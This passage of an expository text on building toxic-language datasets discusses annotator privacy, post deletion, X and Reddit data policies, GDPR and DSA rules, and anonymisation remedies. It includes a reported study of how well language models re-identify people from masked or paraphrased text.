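Builders should take the same care with annotators. *ToxiREX* used three annotators per language and reports their demographics and personal experiences with toxic language. With groups that small, a colleague might be able to work out who gave which answer. Reporting totals for the whole project would lower this risk but make it harder to see whether one language's annotators shared a background.

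### Deletion

Storing the text of neighbouring comments preserves the evidence for a label, but also words that their authors may later delete. Sharing only IDs avoids this, because recipients can retrieve only what is still online. However, they then lose much of the context, and what they lose isn't a random sample.

Menini and colleagues could retrieve only 38% of the abusive tweets in their source collection, compared with 55% of the others, so the share of abusive tweets fell from 32% to 25%. They suggest that some users had deleted their tweets and that Twitter had suspended other users. Suspensions probably remove some of the worst abuse, and users delete posts they regret. When people leave a platform because of harassment, their side of the conversation may also disappear.

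Losing parent comments can distort a dataset even if all types of reply survive at the same rate. Suppose a collection has 1,000 replies that object to an abusive parent (counter speech) and 1,000 ordinary replies to harmless parents. If 55% of each type of reply survive, and parents survive independently at the rates above, about 209 counter speech replies and 303 ordinary replies will survive along with their parents. Counter speech then makes up 41% of the complete pairs instead of 50%, although it is one of the categories that most need context.

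*Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts* (Reagle, 2023) found that most interviewees weren't very worried about copies of their deleted posts surviving in datasets, provided that nobody could easily connect the copies to their identity or other activity. They seem more relaxed than the respondents to the Twitter survey, perhaps because the survey question didn't offer that protection. Linked threads and author histories make it harder to provide.

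Uncontrolled archives are harder to defend. Yu and colleagues collected Reddit comments through Pushshift, an independent archive of the site. Reagle writes in *On TheoryOfReddit* that Pushshift struggled to keep up with deletion requests and that some people used it to find messages others had deleted.

A dataset builder could delete a post's text once the post is taken down and keep only a short code, such as "parent insulted the writer". The code would preserve the reason for a label without the author's words, but researchers would lose the wording and tone. They should also check that the platform's terms allow them to keep notes about deleted posts.

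### What platforms and the law allow

Under the *Developer Policy* of X, formerly Twitter, public datasets can generally contain only IDs. Anyone who stores posts must change or delete their copies when the originals change or disappear from X, including when an account becomes private. Developers also need written permission to publish research that tries to identify content that breaks X's rules, which would presumably cover many studies of hate speech.

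X's *Restricted use cases* bars developers from inferring a user's health, religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation, or storing such inferences, so they can't fill in an identity field by guessing from someone's posts. The same page lets them privately share up to 50,000 full posts per recipient per day, but the *Developer Policy* sets the limit at 500. Researchers who want to share full threads should get X's agreement in writing.

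Under Reddit's *Responsible Builder Policy*, researchers can't keep data longer than their immediate project strictly needs, and they must rerun their queries to account for deletions. This makes it difficult to maintain a fixed test set that other teams can use for years. Reddit also restricted access to its data in April 2023. According to House Science Committee Democrats (2024), the change was aimed at large AI companies but also affected researchers' tools and archives.

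The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats religion, political opinions, ethnicity, health and sexual orientation as special categories of data, which organisations can't process without a specific exemption. In 2022, the EU's highest court ruled that these categories include information that reveals someone's sexual orientation indirectly. One exemption covers information that people have clearly made public about themselves. It might apply to a user who writes about her own cancer, but not to a friend's question about her chemotherapy. Another exemption covers scientific research that has a basis in EU or national law and uses suitable safeguards, such as collecting no more data than necessary. Replacing usernames with codes is a useful safeguard, but the GDPR still applies to a team that can link the codes back to people.

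Since October 2025, detailed rules under the EU's Digital Services Act have let researchers request non-public data from very large platforms. National regulators vet the researchers, who must be studying risks to society in the EU and have a plan to protect the data. X's usual limits on sharing don't apply to researchers with access under the Act, who must follow the Act's procedures instead. These rules may help a team obtain complete threads, but they don't entitle it to publish them. They also cover only platforms the EU has designated as very large, which didn't include Reddit in August 2024.

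### Comparing the remedies

Each remedy protects people from different risks and removes different evidence. In the case of the head teacher's reply:

| Remedy | What it protects | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Coarser date and role, such as "2026" and "senior staff" | The writer, from someone narrowing down the fields | How soon Easter is, and whether the writer can dismiss the trainee |
| Paraphrase | Both people, from a search for the exact text | Tone, slang, dialect and some sarcasm |
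| Summary, such as "a new employee complains about work" | The trainee's words | The trainee's tone, and whatever the summariser leaves out |
| Controlled access | Both people, from the public | Nothing for approved users, but everyone else loses the data |
| Context shown to annotators but not released | The trainee, from recipients and the public | Later users' ability to check the label or train a classifier on the context |

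Coarser fields can make an author much harder to identify. Suppose 100,000 members commented in 2026 and a tenth of them are senior staff. If the last two details narrow the group as before, about 42 people fit the record instead of one. But "senior staff" includes people who have no power over the trainee. It may be better to store the facts that affect the label, such as "three weeks before Easter" and "manages the person addressed", without the exact date or job title.

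None of this helps much if the target comment is still online and the dataset quotes it exactly. Anyone could search for the comment and find the thread, including the parent comment that the builder had paraphrased or withheld. Paraphrasing only works if the target is paraphrased too, and then the dataset no longer contains what the author wrote. For example, "I doubt you'll still be here by the holidays" is close in meaning to the head teacher's reply but sounds less like a joke. A builder should have new annotators label a sample of the paraphrases to see whether the labels change.

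Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested how well changes to a text prevent identification. They used public information about real people to generate interviews, then had 12 combinations of models and settings try to name the people. Kimi K3 was one of the strongest:

| Change to the interview | Average identified | Identified by Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Names and similar details masked | 62.0% | 85.3% |
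| Details masked and text paraphrased | 45.9% | 65.0% |
| Identifying details replaced with false ones | 34.2% | 56.6% |

At least one model had already identified each of the 143 interviews in this test, so the percentages are much higher than they would be for a random sample. The interviews also contain about 800 words from each person, far more than a typical comment. The comparison between methods still suggests that masking names does little by itself. Kimi K3 is a particular concern because anyone can download it, so its developer can't reliably stop people from using it to identify people.

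False details worked best, and some of them wouldn't affect a label. Changing "island school" to "mountain school" hides the location and leaves the possible threat intact, but changing "head teacher" to "trainee" would make the label wrong. False details can also point to somebody else. Someone who runs a real mountain school could be blamed for a comment she didn't write. Even when the correct name was in the search results, models that chose the wrong answer named another specific person 81.6% of the time.

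Controlled access loses the least evidence for conversations that depend on exact wording. If researchers work on the dataset builder's computers and can't download the threads, the builder can also delete a comment for everyone at once. But small teams may struggle to get approval, and someone has to pay for the system and check applications.

Keeping the context private after annotation is simpler. The public dataset then contains the target and its in-context label, perhaps with a reason such as "the writer manages the person addressed". Other researchers can use it to test classifiers that read only the target, but not to find out whether reading the parent would help. A hosted service could test this by running other teams' classifiers on the private threads and returning only the scores. Wen and Li decided not to release their interviews and are designing a hosted service for them.
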